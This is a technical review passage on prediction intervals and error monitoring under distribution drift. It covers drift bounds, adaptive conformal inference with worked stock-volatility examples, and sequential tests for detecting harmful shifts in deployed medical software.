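Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the distribution of examples change and measured the change by total variation distance. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* shows that when the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts, the tolerable drift rate is proportional to ε³/d, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the allowed excess error and d is the VC dimension. Noisy labels make drift harder to tolerate because the sampling error from m examples shrinks like √(d/m) rather than d/m, and balancing √(d/m) against the drift gives the cube.

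Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced the distance between distributions with the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss that the drift causes for any model in the class. A drift that leaves every model's loss unchanged then adds no extra error, much as a drift that leaves the errors unchanged does not weaken the guarantee in the theorem of Barber and colleagues. If the discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ, their best window is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and the extra error to (dΔ)^(1/3). The window formula for intervals does not include d because calibration estimates only the margin, a single number. A forecaster may therefore recalibrate a complex model on a window much too short to retrain it.

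### Results on the electricity data

Barber and colleagues ran three methods on the data in their original order and again after shuffling them. The shuffled data are exchangeable, so they serve as a control. The third method also gives recent points more weight when fitting the model. Widths are in the units of the data file.

| Method | Coverage, original order | Width, original order | Coverage, shuffled | Width, shuffled |
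|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weighted errors | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weighted errors and weighted model fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

Over 3,344 predictions, the ordinary method missed about 495 times, while exact 90% coverage would have meant 334 misses. Most of the extra misses came in a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfer was noisier than before. Margins based on the quieter early data were too narrow, and coverage recovered when the noise subsided. If the noise had fallen steadily, the same method would have covered more than 90% of the outcomes.

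The ordinary method reached 89.9% on the shuffled data, so the shortfall came from the order of the data. But shuffling removes both the drift and the correlation between neighboring points, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The two weighted methods differ by only 0.3 points in coverage, which is within chance variation, but they differ more clearly in width. Weighting only the errors made the intervals 7% wider than the ordinary method's, while weighting the model as well made them 7% narrower, because a model fitted to recent data predicted better.

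In simulations without drift, weighting the errors widened the intervals by only about 2%, from 3.31 to 3.39. When the model's true coefficients moved steadily over 2,000 points, coverage averaged 83.8% without weighting and 88.8% with it.

### Can anyone know the drift rate?

The main objection to the bound is that ε is assumed. Barber and colleagues did not estimate it for the electricity data, so the 89% coverage is an observation about one series. If ε were 0.0005, the theorem would have guaranteed only 80% coverage. The formula with ε also assumes independent points, but electricity use in neighboring half hours is correlated. Although the general theorem allows correlation, swapping an old point with a new one can then disturb the pattern around both and make the distances large, which weakens the guarantee.

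Estimating ε from the data is difficult because each time step provides a single observation from its own distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) states that the drift error can't be estimated in this setting. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that even with many observations per step, finite samples don't give accurate estimates of the distance between whole distributions. Past drift also doesn't limit how large the next change can be.

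Barber and colleagues reply that forecasters need only qualitative knowledge of the drift. If the drift is gradual, decaying weights are likely to keep the gap small even if nobody knows the rate, and they don't reduce coverage if there is no drift. This is a good reason to use the weights, but a grid operator still can't tell from it whether a 90% interval actually has 88% or 80% coverage.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window from the data without estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares averages over the last r observations with averages over the last 2r. If they differ by no more than sampling noise would explain, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. Drift too small to show up in this comparison adds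 an error at most about as large as the noise. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, although the constant in the proof is large.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, apply a similar idea to prediction intervals. For each candidate window, they compute a margin and check how often it would have covered the errors in every shorter, more recent window. They treat any departure from 90% coverage beyond what noise explains as evidence of drift. They then choose the window where estimated drift plus noise is smallest.

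The method was tested on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, in weekly batches. Its coverage was off by 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the forecasting model. A fixed window of 16 weeks did slightly better, at 3.0 points, but nobody would have known in advance to choose 16. A one-week window was off by about 6.3 points, and using the full history gave an error of 3.6 to 6.2 points.

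Their tables also show decaying weights doing worse than the adaptive window. This comparison is doubtful because the results for r = 0.99 match those for the full history almost exactly. At r = 0.99, the weights halve every 69 weeks, so the results should be closer to those for a 200-week window than to those for all 826 weeks.

The guarantees for both adaptive methods apply to the most recent distribution that produced data. Applying them to a forecast for the next half hour also requires assuming that the distribution will change no more than usual in that time. Just after an abrupt change, the best window is very short and the guarantee is almost uninformative.

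Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, allows correlated errors, as long as the correlation fades as the errors get further apart in time. Halkiewicz describes drift relative to the length T of the whole series and finds that the best window of recent errors grows like T^(2/3) when the distribution changes smoothly. The formula again contains constants that can't be determined from the data, so Halkiewicz recommends trying several windows on past errors and keeping the one with the best Winkler score, which penalizes both wide intervals and misses. On six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition, using only recent errors gave better scores than using the full history in 86% of comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3%. The best windows grew with the length of the series to the power 0.61 (confidence interval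 0.42 to 0.81), which is consistent with both two-thirds and one-half.

Newer methods also set the weights or determine when to discard old data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns weights by minimizing an estimated bound on the coverage gap, using unlabeled data from the target distribution. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) restarts calibration whenever a statistical test detects substantial drift. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) uses weights to choose between models. Unlike Barber and colleagues' bound on average coverage, its bound includes a noise term that grows as the weights concentrate on fewer data points.

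The most recent data are also not always the most similar to current conditions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a heat wave, which may resemble one from two years ago more than the weather two days earlier. Some methods therefore give more weight to past errors from similar conditions.

In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested one such method, which compares the cyclical patterns in recent data. They had earlier reported that it narrowed intervals by 28% on household electricity demand and 42% on hourly temperature, compared with a method that adjusts its intervals according to whether each one contained the actual value. They traced both gains to a mistake in the comparison. Their intervals were centered on the previous hour's value, while the competing intervals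 were centered on the value 24 hours earlier, which was a worse forecast.

With the same forecast and comparable settings, interval widths differed by at most 0.43% on electricity and weather data, and the new method's intervals were about 6% wider on financial data. Tuning left the similarity weights nearly equal on electricity and weather. The study tested one similarity measure, added to a method that already adjusts to its own misses, so other measures may do better.

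## Stock-market volatility: intervals that assume nothing about drift

Decaying weights keep the coverage gap small only if drift is slow, and nobody can check that in advance. Another approach is to widen the next interval whenever recent ones have missed too often. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed that this gives the target miss rate in the long run, however the data change. They first tested it on stock prices.

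They define a day's volatility as the square of the price's fractional change since the previous day, so a 2% move counts as 0.0004. They forecast it with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in finance that predicts tomorrow's volatility as a constant, plus a multiple of today's volatility, plus a multiple of the forecast for today. They refit the model every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years.

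The error is the gap between actual and forecast volatility, divided by the forecast. For a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction would use the 1,125th smallest of the last 1,250 errors as the margin. If the model were exactly right, the interval would run from zero to about 2.7 times the forecast. With a forecast of 0.0004, it would cover any price move up to 3.3%.

### The update

The 1,125th smallest error leaves out the largest 10% of past errors. Adaptive conformal inference turns this 10% into an allowance that changes every day. Let α be the target miss rate, αₜ the allowance on day t, and missₜ equal to 1 if that day's interval missed and 0 if it did not. Then

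αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − missₜ)

where γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 10% target, a hit raises the allowance by 0.05 percentage points and a miss lowers it by 0.45 points. One miss cancels nine hits, so the allowance stays level only if one interval in ten misses.

| Day | Allowance | Error used as the margin (of 1,250) | Result | Next allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 1,125th smallest | Hit | 10.05% |
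| 2 | 10.05% | 1,125th smallest | Miss | 9.60% |
| 3 | 9.60% | 1,130th smallest | Miss | 9.15% |
| 4 | 9.15% | 1,136th smallest | Hit | 9.20% |
| 5 | 9.20% | 1,135th smallest | Miss | 8.75% |

On the sixth day the margin is the 1,141st smallest error. If the model were exactly right, the largest move covered would have grown only from 3.3% to 3.4%, so the interval adjusts slowly at this step size. The interval contains every possible value if the allowance falls below zero and is empty if the allowance rises above 100%.

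### Why the long-run miss rate is right

The allowance always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is below zero, the interval contains everything and cannot miss, so the allowance rises at the next step. Every step is smaller than γ, so a step down from zero or above cannot take the allowance below −γ. When the allowance is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the allowance falls, and the same reasoning gives the upper limit.

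Adding up the updates over T days gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ (αT − number of misses), with t = T

Since the allowance stays in its range, the left-hand side is never larger in size than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. Dividing by γT gives

| miss rate − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the prices. With a starting allowance of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the bound after T days is 181/T. The miss rate is therefore within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 days and about 1.8 points after 10,000 days, or roughly 40 years of trading.

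The bound is much tighter against too many misses than against too few. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) uses a one-sided version in which the numerator is only α + γ. With the same settings, the method can make at most 21 more misses than the target, so the miss rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 days. But the guarantee would still hold if there were no misses in those 1,000 days, meaning the intervals had been too wide for four years.

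### Results on twelve stocks

Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and compared their method with one that kept the allowance at 10%. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years. Even if each interval independently had exactly a 90% chance of success, coverage over 500 days would vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

The paper's main results cover four stocks: Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The fixed method's coverage moved far from 90% on these stocks, most clearly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance. Gibbs and Candès chose these four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the main results overstate how often it fails. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they tested.

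The good results also depend on dividing each error by the forecast. With the raw gap between actual and forecast volatility, the adaptive method's coverage swung much further from 90%. Raw errors grow when the market is turbulent, so the right allowance keeps changing and a small step size adjusts it too slowly. The long-run guarantee is the same for both kinds of error, so it doesn't explain the difference.

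In a second test, the researchers predicted Joe Biden's 2020 votes in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed close to 90%.

### What long-run coverage leaves out

Adaptive conformal inference can meet its guarantee in almost the same way as the forecaster who issues nine infinite intervals and then an empty one. With a step size of 10 and a starting allowance of 10%, a hit raises the allowance to 110%, so the next interval is empty and misses. The allowance then falls to −790%, and the next eight intervals are infinite before it returns to 10%. If the first interval misses instead, the next nine are infinite.

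Either way, the method misses exactly once every ten days and gives only one useful interval. The bound for this step size is 1.09/T, far tighter than 181/T, so a forecaster who chose the step size by the bound would choose a useless method.

Misses can also come one after another. Suppose a crash begins when the allowance is 10%, and volatility then exceeds the upper end of every interval. With a step size of 0.005, it takes 23 misses to push the allowance below zero, so the intervals could fail every day for about a month of trading. It then takes 207 hits to bring the allowance back to 10%. The long-run miss rate would still be on target, but an investor would have no protection during the crash and wide intervals for most of the following year.

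Finally, the update requires knowing whether each interval missed. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a hospital may need weeks of chart review to learn which patients had sepsis.

### Tuning the step size

The ideal allowance on a given day is the one that would give exactly 90% coverage, and the best step size depends on how fast it moves. For data from a simple model of a changing environment, Gibbs and Candès proved a bound on the typical difference between the actual miss rate and the 10% target. The bound is smallest when the step size is √(2m), where m is the average daily movement of the ideal allowance. By this rule, a step size of 0.005 is best if the ideal allowance moves by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and even then the bound is about 7 percentage points. The theorem helps explain the trade-off but gives little assurance about any one day.

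Since nobody knows m, later methods learn the step size from the data. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of the update side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. Each day, their method does the following:

1. It finds the largest allowance that would still have covered the day's outcome.
2. It charges each copy a loss for the distance between its own allowance and that one. With a 90% target, the loss per unit of distance is nine times as high for a miss as for an interval that was too wide.
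3. It reduces the weights of copies with large losses, then shares out a small part of the total weight equally so that no copy drops out.
4. It uses the weighted average of the eight allowances for the next interval.

Because the weights favor recent performance, the method can change its step size quickly. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues (2022) also combined several step sizes, but weighted them by their performance over the whole history. In a simulation that went from small shifts to large ones and back, the earlier method was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it. It did slightly better on data without drift.

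The newer method also has a guarantee for every window of a chosen length, such as 500 days. Under some smoothness conditions, the guarantee bounds the average squared distance between the allowance used and the ideal one. One term of the bound shrinks as the window gets longer, and another grows the more the ideal allowance moves. The guarantee for short periods therefore depends on the amount of drift again, although the forecaster no longer has to know that amount to run the method.

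On the same four stocks, coverage over 500 days stayed near 90% with both kinds of error and without retuning. When errors were divided by the forecast, coverage varied around 90% in almost the same way as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. This partly answers the objection by Bastani and colleagues (2022) that adaptive intervals might reach their target only by alternating between too wide and too narrow. In Gibbs and Candès' simulations, where the ideal allowance is known, the learned allowance followed it closely.

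Putting more weight on recent data can leave the long-run miss rate slightly off target, though Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) later handled windows of every length at once.

### Control theory and delayed outcomes

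The update works like a thermostat, which turns up the heating when a room is too cold. Later researchers borrowed more from control engineering. Conformal PID is named after proportional–integral–derivative controllers, which react to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Bellman conformal inference, by Yang and colleagues (2024), forecasts intervals several steps ahead and chooses the allowance that best balances their width against the risk of a miss. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, note that the Bellman method keeps the long-run guarantee. Planning ahead can make the intervals narrower, but the guarantee has the same limitations as before.

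El Halabi and Brandt study forecasts made several steps ahead. If a forecaster predicts volatility five trading days ahead, the result of each forecast arrives five days later. Their method uses that result to update the allowance from the day the forecast was made, so the allowance for day 6 depends only on day 1's allowance and the result of day 1's forecast. Days 11 and 16 continue the same chain, and the other days form four more. Each chain is an ordinary adaptive method that updates once every five days.

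The proof above applies to each chain separately, so the possible deviations add up. With a step size of 0.005, the long-run bound becomes 5 × 181/T, or about 9 percentage points after 10,000 days instead of 1.8. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also runs several copies of a method in turn, for a learner that sees outcomes only when it asks for them. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps a single sequence and updates it whenever an outcome arrives. With delays of up to D rounds, constants in its guarantee grow by a factor of D.

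How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time the dependence between errors takes to fade. This ratio explained the quality of the intervals well in simulations where each error depended directly on the last. It explained overall quality less well in simulated GARCH data, but it did show when dividing errors by the forecast volatility stopped helping. An old volatility estimate may describe a calm market that has since become turbulent.

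### Measuring the error on every day

Regret is a stricter measure of a method. It adds up the distance between 90% and each day's actual coverage probability given the past data, so days above 90% no longer offset days below it. An interval that contains everything is 10 points off and an empty one is 90 points off, so the trick of using nine infinite intervals and one empty one has an average regret of 18 points a day.

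Gui and colleagues show that adaptive conformal inference has more regret than necessary on independent data. With a constant step size, the margin keeps moving after every outcome. Shrinking the step over time reduces this movement but weakens the long-run guarantee. If the miss rate must approach its target like 1/√T over T days, the adaptive method's total regret grows like T^0.75. Their method keeps this growth to √T by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the count of misses would otherwise break the limit. Over 10,000 days, T^0.75 is 1,000 and √T is 100, before constants.

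*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* presents a method that recalibrates when a test detects drift. With N abrupt changes in T days, the method's regret grows like √((N + 1)T). With gradual drift, it grows like √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the total drift in the errors' distribution, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The paper also proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that sets its margin from past errors can do better in the worst case. With three abrupt changes in 10,000 days, the first formula gives 200, or an average of two percentage points a day, before constants and logarithms.

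These results require independent data and an error-scoring method trained on separate data. Stock volatility is not independent from day to day, although errors divided by a good forecast may be nearly so. The constants are also very large. The drift test compares the number of misses in recent windows with the number expected. It runs in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and the proof sets a very high threshold for detecting drift. With a 90% target, the test could not detect drift in the first 9,800 days even if every day were a miss. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows over very long periods but gives little indication of how quickly a trader would notice a crash.

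### Guarantees at any stopping time

People often decide when to act by looking at the data. For example, an analyst may collect observations until the interval is narrow enough to use. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage at any time fixed in advance, but an analyst who stops this way may do so when the interval is too narrow.

Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct intervals that are valid at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data. They prove that, for a 90% target, this is equivalent to the lowest coverage in the sequence averaging at least 90%. Their method uses a higher quantile of past errors than ordinary conformal prediction. In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 points with that target, the lowest coverage averaged 83.8% for ordinary intervals and 89.0% for theirs. The guarantee assumes independent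 draws from one distribution, so it does not hold under drift.

Fang proves that, under unrestricted drift, no method can keep the miss probability of every interval below a target unless it issues infinite intervals. This is because the forecaster must choose each interval before seeing the outcome, and the distribution may then move outside it. A bound on the average miss probability is still possible, because one failure has little effect on a long average.

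This average differs from the miss rate in the 2021 proof, which counts actual misses. An interval with a 30% chance of missing may still contain the outcome by luck. Fang's method uses a confidence sequence to add a margin for luck to the count of misses, then feeds the total into the adaptive update. It also holds some of the allowance in reserve and issues an infinite interval whenever too little is left to cover a miss. The average miss probability since the start then stays below the target at all times, with a chosen level of confidence (95% in Fang's simulations).

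With a 5% target, the method has to wait before taking any risk, because an interval in period 10 that was certain to miss would already bring the average miss probability to at least 10%. Fang ran 500 simulations of 10,000 periods each, with a 5% target and abrupt changes after periods 4,000 and 7,000. The table gives the median, over the 500 runs, of the highest average miss probability reached since the start.

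| Method | Highest average miss probability | Infinite intervals, first 4,000 periods | Median width of the other intervals, last 3,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 7.9% | 0% | 13.16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 0% | 14.75 |
| Fang's method | 3.9% | 16% | 15.07 |

Most of the infinite intervals came at the start, and later intervals were only 2% wider than those of the 2021 method. But when Fang required the guarantee to hold over the latest 500 periods, the method issued infinite intervals 96% of the time. A 5% target permits only 25 misses in 500 periods, while the method's allowance for chance keeps growing with the total length of monitoring. Fang therefore recommends windows that lengthen as monitoring continues, or a monitoring period with a fixed end.

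## Medical software after approval: detecting when error has risen

Adaptive conformal inference changes a stock forecaster's margin every day without outside approval, but the maker of an approved medical device has less freedom to make changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, so a model that needs retraining every few months could be under review much of the time.

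In December 2022 Congress created another route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorizes it, can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency asks for a description of each change, a protocol, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release of the update, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. For example, the maker of software that finds bleeding in brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and release the result only if its sensitivity stays above a stated level. A new intended use would still need review.

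Such a plan governs changes to the software, but patients, scanners and treatments change even if the software does not. In January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA encouraged makers to plan how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect and what should trigger a response. It said the request did not set out regulatory expectations. A trigger needs a statistical rule that detects a real decline without stopping good software.

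### Why a weekly test ends in a false alarm

A hospital might review a new batch of charts every week and apply an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the software never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

When each test uses all the charts collected so far, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but it still grows. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that a test with a 5% error rate has about a 32% chance of giving a false alarm when applied 50 times to accumulating data. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap for anyone who monitors a deployed model.

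The hospital could divide the 5% among the weeks, giving week i a share proportional to 1/i² so that the shares add up to 5%. This is valid, but by week 52 the test would need a result that chance produces about once in 89,000 tries. The correction is too strict because it ignores the overlap between the tests.

### Betting against the claim that the software is fine

A confidence sequence avoids both problems because its bounds hold simultaneously at all times, however often someone checks them. One way to construct it is to bet against the claim that the error rate is at most some value m.

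The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Let zᵢ be 1 if the software gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise. After t cases the wealth is

Wₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − m))

where the stake λᵢ is between 0 and 1/m and the bettor chooses it before seeing case i. With m = 10% and a stake of 5/9, a mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.944. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the bettor loses on average.

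Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches a given level when the claim is true. In that case no round raises the expected wealth, so a bettor who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 40 has an expected wealth of at most 1 on stopping. That expectation would exceed 1 if the wealth reached 40 more than one time in 40, so the chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 2.5%, even if the monitoring never ends.

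Making such bets against every candidate value of m gives a lower confidence sequence. After each case, the lower bound is the smallest m against which the wealth has stayed below 40. The probability that this bound never exceeds the true error rate is at least 97.5%.

### The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned confidence sequences into an alarm for deployed models. The null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to refute, is

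risk on target ≤ risk on source + tolerance

The user chooses the tolerance, which is the largest increase in risk that does not call for action. Since nobody knows either risk, the test uses an upper bound U on the source risk, computed once before release, and a lower confidence sequence Lₜ on the target risk, updated as labeled cases arrive. The alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

The two bounds share the allowance for false alarms. Suppose the upper bound on source risk, U, is too low with probability at most δ_S, and the lower bound on target risk, Lₜ, is ever too high with probability at most δ_T. If the null hypothesis is true and neither bound is wrong, then Lₜ ≤ target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance, so the alarm does not sound. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ_S + δ_T.

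For example, suppose that software for reading retinal photographs made 50 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, and that the hospital accepts a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, split equally between the two bounds. The exact binomial upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 6.5%. With a tolerance of 3.5 percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 10%, which happens when a bet against 10% reaches a wealth of 40. The table shows roughly how many labeled cases this takes for two fixed stakes, each the best for a particular error rate.

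| True error rate in use | Stake designed for 15% | Stake designed for 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 cases | 200 cases |
| 15% | 300 cases | 450 cases |
| 12% | Wealth shrinks on average | 1,750 cases |

A stake designed for a large rise in error can miss a small one, so practical methods adjust the stake using the results of earlier cases. Uncertainty about the error rate at approval also delays the alarm. If the true rate at approval was 5%, it could nearly double before the test was likely to reject the null hypothesis. Testing 10,000 cases before release, with the same error rate, would reduce U to below 5.5% and the threshold to below 9%.

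The test works for any loss as long as it is bounded, including whether a prediction set misses the true outcome. The hospital needs true outcomes, although these can arrive late or in batches.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Many drift detectors look for any change in the data, but Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that only harmful shifts, which raise the risk by more than a set tolerance, should set off an alarm. A benign shift leaves the risk about the same or lowers it. For example, if a clinic starts seeing more patients whose photographs are easy to read, the inputs change but the error rate falls.

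One study tested a digit-reading network on blurred, scribbled-over and displaced images, and counted a change as harmful if it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs, only displacement was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the least harmful to a person. A second experiment added fog to photographs and tracked how often prediction sets with a 10% target miss rate left out the true label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

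They also examined conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. In simulations with slow drift, the martingales responded similarly to benign and harmful drift. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because data drawn entirely from the new distribution are exchangeable.

Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the chosen loss. For example, a drop in sepsis prevalence is harmless if the monitor tracks the overall error rate, but it can be harmful if the monitor counts only mistakes among flagged patients.

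### How a running average hides late trouble

The betting bound of Podkopaev and Ramdas assumes that the target risk is constant. If the risk drifts, they use a different confidence sequence, which requires only that cases be independent and bounds the running risk, the average risk over all cases since release.

A long good record keeps this average low even after the error rate rises. If the retinal software is wrong on 5% of its first 2,000 cases and on 20% after that, the running risk takes another 1,000 cases to reach 10%. By then the software has made about 150 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. If the good period had lasted 10,000 cases, the delay would have been 5,000 cases. The statistical margin would add to the delay.

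*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter null hypothesis, that the risk given the past never exceeds a fixed limit. A betting test of this hypothesis needs no assumption of independence or gradual change, because no round favors the bettor while the hypothesis is true.

However, a fixed stake is a poor choice when trouble starts late. In the example, the stake designed for 15% would lose almost all its wealth during the 2,000 good cases and would then need about 2,000 bad ones to recover and reach 40. Timans and colleagues set the stake to

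(average loss − limit) / (variance + (average loss − limit)²)

with a floor of zero and a cap of half the largest allowed stake. While the average loss is below the limit, the stake is zero and the wealth stays put. If the average covered the whole history, the bettor would still react slowly, so they use only a window of recent cases. They warn that a short window raises the chance of false alarms when the recent evidence is misleading. Their approximate formula for the worst-case delay also grows with the time before the shift.

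In one experiment, a network trained on 11 years of satellite images to classify land use was monitored on a stream of data from the following five years. The limit on the miss rate and the false-alarm probability were both 10%. The wealth process detected violations faster than the other methods with a guarantee. The plain running average of the losses, which has no guarantee for this hypothesis, rejected some settings too early. Results were similar for a naval gas turbine with a slowly wearing compressor.

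Another remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average is at least 1/δ cases, which is only 40 when δ = 2.5%. To guarantee an average of 100,000 cases, each test must reach a wealth of 100,000 before raising the alarm, and detecting the retinal software's rise to 20% would take about 325 cases instead of 100. The delay would be about the same whenever the rise occurred.

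### Monitoring calibration

Some medical software gives probabilities, which can become misleading even if the error rate stays the same. Farran's PITMonitor tracks the probability integral transform, which is the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If a model gave a 30% chance to a hospital stay of four days or less and the patient stayed four days, the value is 0.30. For a perfectly calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

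The monitor ranks each new value among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, by the same argument that supports conformal prediction. The monitor bets that new ranks will fall where earlier ones clustered. Since nobody knows when a change might start, it combines bets that start at every possible time.

The test's null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The test therefore raises no alarm if the software was badly calibrated at approval and stays equally bad, but it can raise one if calibration improves. The signal also fades as new outcomes join the comparison group, so the test can miss a change that follows a long stable period.

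Farran simulated 10,000 streams with a change after 2,500 outcomes. The monitor gave a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of them, against a limit of 5%, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 outcomes for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that at first affected only part of the input range. ADWIN, an older detector that adapts the length of its window, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 outcomes for the same changes, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams. It did better than the monitor on every measure in this test, but it has no guarantee that holds over unlimited monitoring. Four of the other six detectors, with their default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

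### Monitoring with few labels

All these methods need true outcomes, and in a hospital an expert may have to review a chart to establish each one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few expert labels with many labels produced by another model. In its simplest form, the estimate of the risk is

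error rate by model labels on unlabeled cases + true error rate on labeled cases − error rate by model labels on labeled cases

Suppose the model's labels give the software an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unreviewed charts. On 100 reviewed charts, the model's labels give 6% and the experts' labels give 9%. The method adds this 3-point difference to the 8%, for an estimate of 11%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the model's labels are poor, although poor labels make it noisier. To limit the noise, the method weights the model's labels according to how well they matched the experts' labels in earlier periods.

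The false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the labeling model, but the labeled and unlabeled cases in each period must be independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee would not hold if reviewers labeled only charts that already looked suspicious.

In an experiment on images that became steadily noisier, each period had one labeled and 15 unlabeled images. The true running risk passed the limit at period 600. Zhang and colleagues' method gave an alarm at about period 760, and the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the labeled images, gave one at about 800. A method without labels gave no alarm. In an experiment on a language model answering exam questions, the running risk passed the limit at period 280, and the first two methods gave alarms at about 500 and 530, respectively. A stronger labeling model shortened the delay, from 509 periods with the weakest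 model to 450 with the strongest. These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, probably much more than a hospital would accept.

### Monitoring without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as a substitute for outcomes. Its method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one.

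1. For a batch of patients, draw many versions of the model and record how often each one's predictions differ from those of the deployed model.
2. Keep the largest of these disagreement rates.
3. Repeat this on many batches of the original kind of data to learn what is normal.
4. In use, raise an alarm if a new batch's rate is above, say, the 95th percentile of the normal ones.

D3M was tested on records from general internal medicine wards, using models that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M gave few alarms. A second model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, became clearly less accurate as the share of older patients rose, and D3M and the competing methods all detected the larger shifts.

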